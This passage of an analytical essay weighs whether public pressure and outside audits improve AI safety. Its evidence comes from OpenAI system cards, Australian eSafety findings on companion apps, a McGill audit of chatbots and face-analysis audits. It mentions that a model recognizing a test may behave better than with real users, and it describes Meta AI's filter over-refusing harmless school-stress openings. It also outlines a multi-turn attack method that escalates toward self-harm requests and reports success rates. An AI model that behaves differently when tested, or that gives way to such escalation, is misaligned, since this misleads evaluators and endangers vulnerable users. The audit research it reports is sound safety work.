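That reasoning resembles the mistake of April 2025, when OpenAI let good results from a user trial outweigh a warning. But this time OpenAI says it looked for unsafe replies in the trial, while in 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model. The 90.1 percent score was also better than the 85.2 percent scored by the version in use in May. Still, the people outside OpenAI who had pushed for these tests had no way to check the trial that OpenAI used to override one of them.

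OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the next month's model, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from over-refusal. These are OpenAI's own tests, however, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real teenager.

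### What companion apps changed for children

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required four makers of companion chatbots to explain how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers the companies' practices from July to September 2025 and the changes they reported afterward.

| Company | A gap in July–September 2025 | Change made or planned |
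|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Children could reach adult chats because age checks were weak | Age checks, and no open-ended chat for Australians under 18, from early 2026 |
| Chai | Took no action when it found users below its minimum age | No free access in Australia; redirects some harmful prompts |
| Nomi | Had seven staff, none dedicated to safety | Age checks and better detection of self-harm material |
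| Chub AI | Did not check prompts for self-harm | Withdrew from Australia |

These are larger changes than a new line in a system prompt, but reputation alone doesn't explain them. Chai told eSafety that it had no free access in Australia "as of March 8th, 2026". New Australian rules on material unsuitable for children took effect the next day, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for a breach. Character.AI was also settling lawsuits that winter. News coverage may have helped bring about the rules and the lawsuits, but by then the companies had direct financial reasons to act.

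eSafety didn't test whether the companies' answers were true. Three of them couldn't give current error rates for their safety tools: Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Character.AI said its monitoring methods didn't produce them.

Limits on companion apps also reach only some of the children at risk. In eSafety's 2026 survey, 79 percent of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8 percent had used a companion app. More than half of the 79 percent had used AI as they might use a companion, such as to get advice or talk about their feelings. A 15-year-old who can no longer talk to a Character.AI character can open ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

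### What outside tests found

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested four of those general chatbots between May and June 2026. They used one AI model to play a determined user, who opened with a harmless subject and spent up to 20 messages working toward a harmful request, such as encouraging a child to harm themselves. A different model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied.

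| Consumer app | Attacks that succeeded, all subjects | Response in 12 conversations about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | Offered crisis help in 5 |
| ChatGPT | 38% | Offered crisis help in 6 |
| Claude | About 7% | Offered crisis help in 11 |
| Meta AI | 5% | Blocked 10 |

Although the test is small, the differences between companies are too large to dismiss. They show that much better protection was technically possible, so Google and OpenAI can't blame the state of the technology for all of their failures. But the test measures resistance to someone trying to get around the rules, not how often a distressed teenager who asks a plain question gets a dangerous answer.

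Meta AI achieved its low figure with a filter that also blocked harmless messages. The filter stopped 87 percent of all the conversations, mostly at the opening message. One of the openings for the self-harm tests was about coping with pressure at school, which a struggling teenager might want to discuss. Claude continued the conversation and usually offered crisis help, so a chatbot can be hard to misuse without shutting people out.

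A single round of tests can't show whether protection has improved since the lawsuits. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and got advice on self-harm from ChatGPT within minutes, but its method was too different to compare its results with those of Steel and colleagues. They could measure change only for Gemini, because Google released a new model partway through their work and they ran the same attacks on both versions.

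| Attacks that succeeded through Gemini's developer service | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Cyberbullying | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All subjects | 58% | 62% |

The newer version also offered crisis help in nine of 12 self-harm conversations, up from two. Self-harm had been the subject of lawsuits and front-page stories, unlike bullying messages written by chatbots. The results fit the explanation that Google worked on the failure that was getting attention and let the other get worse, but there are far too few of them to prove it. All the cyberbullying results come from one kind of request, and Google may not have intended either change.

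If attention did explain the difference, it still helped users in one way. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that usable advice on self-harm is more dangerous than a nasty message that a bully could have written alone. The overall score doesn't reflect this because it weights the two equally.

### What bad financial advice lacks

In the cases where public pressure worked, critics could name a company, show other people the failure and point to someone it hurt. Bad financial advice meets some of these conditions.

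| Failure | Was a company named? | Could outsiders repeat the test? | Whom could critics point to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in face analysis | Yes | Yes, and they did | Darker-skinned women |
| Flattery | Yes | Yes, by sharing a bad idea with ChatGPT | Users whose delusions it had encouraged |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes, though few used the same test twice | Children who had died, and their families |
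| Bad financial advice | Yes, by Which? and Saturn | Yes, but Which? changed its questions | Almost nobody |

The biggest obstacle to public pressure is probably the lack of an identifiable victim. The face analysis audit found failures that had no single victim, but darker-skinned women could recognize themselves in the results, and civil rights groups took up the issue. Savers who earn too little interest, by contrast, don't know that they have anything in common.

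The lack of a consistent test is easier to fix. Because Which? changed its questions, its second test couldn't show which companies had corrected their mistakes. Raji and Buolamwini could show this for Microsoft, Megvii and IBM because they reused the same photos. Naming several companies also lets each one see that a competitor has done better.

A consumer group could do the same for banks. It could ask each bank's chatbot which of the bank's instant-access accounts pays the most, compare the answer with the rates on the bank's website, publish the results by name and repeat the test six months later. To show readers how a customer could be harmed, it could work out what each wrong answer would cost someone with £20,000. This wouldn't be expensive. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on outside AI services for their whole audit, not counting staff time and their own computers.

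Such a test could also show whether publicity itself makes companies improve, which *Actionable Auditing* couldn't. Suppose the group tested 20 banks, told each of them all the results in private, and then published the names of ten chosen at random. If those ten improved more than the others over the next six months, publicity would be the reason, because every bank had the same information. The group could then name the other ten.

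Developers have made some progress on financial errors without a scandal. OpenAI's August 2026 safety report tested models for factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The error rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of OpenAI's two new models, was more than 60 percent lower than that of an earlier default model. This is good evidence against the idea that companies improve only what embarrasses them. But OpenAI gives one result for all three subjects, so the financial answers may have improved much less than the medical ones. The test also looks for false statements, so it might miss a reply that left out a better savings account.

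### Do companies just learn to pass the test?

A common objection to public tests is that companies will fix only what the tests measure, and *Saving Face* supports it. Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated their products' gap between groups in guessing gender, the task that public audits had tested. When the same products guessed age, the gaps were 29.5 and 29.1 points, and darker-skinned women again got the worst results. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks those audits cover.

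Age is also harder to guess, which could explain some of the difference. All three products did worst on it, and Microsoft and Amazon had smaller gaps on other tasks that hadn't drawn the same scrutiny. But similar patterns have appeared elsewhere. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed gender stereotypes in its translations, but the problem turned up in other languages in 2021, according to *Everyday algorithm auditing*. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable replies rose by 47 percentage points on the new test for emotional reliance and 65 on the new test for mental health, compared with five on threatening harassment, an ordinary category with plenty of room for improvement.

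A narrow improvement can still be worth having. Some of the improvement may apply only to the first audit's photos, because the researchers' paper gave enough detail for the companies to rebuild the set, even though the researchers hadn't shared it with them. But Microsoft also did well on the different photos in *Saving Face*, which suggests that its software had become better at guessing the gender of darker-skinned women. The worse danger is that a test draws effort toward something of little value. Raji and colleagues point out that software that guesses gender can harm transgender people even when it performs well on a test. No accuracy score would have led to the decisions that followed protests against racism in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police.

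Outsiders also need to do the scoring themselves. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence.

For savings rates, training to the test would give customers roughly what they want. Rates change, so a bank couldn't pass for long by teaching its chatbot a list of answers. It would have to connect the chatbot to its current rates, which would help every customer who asked about them. The bank might still neglect advice on debt or pensions. The consumer group could discourage this by adding questions on an unannounced subject each time, while keeping some questions the same to measure progress.
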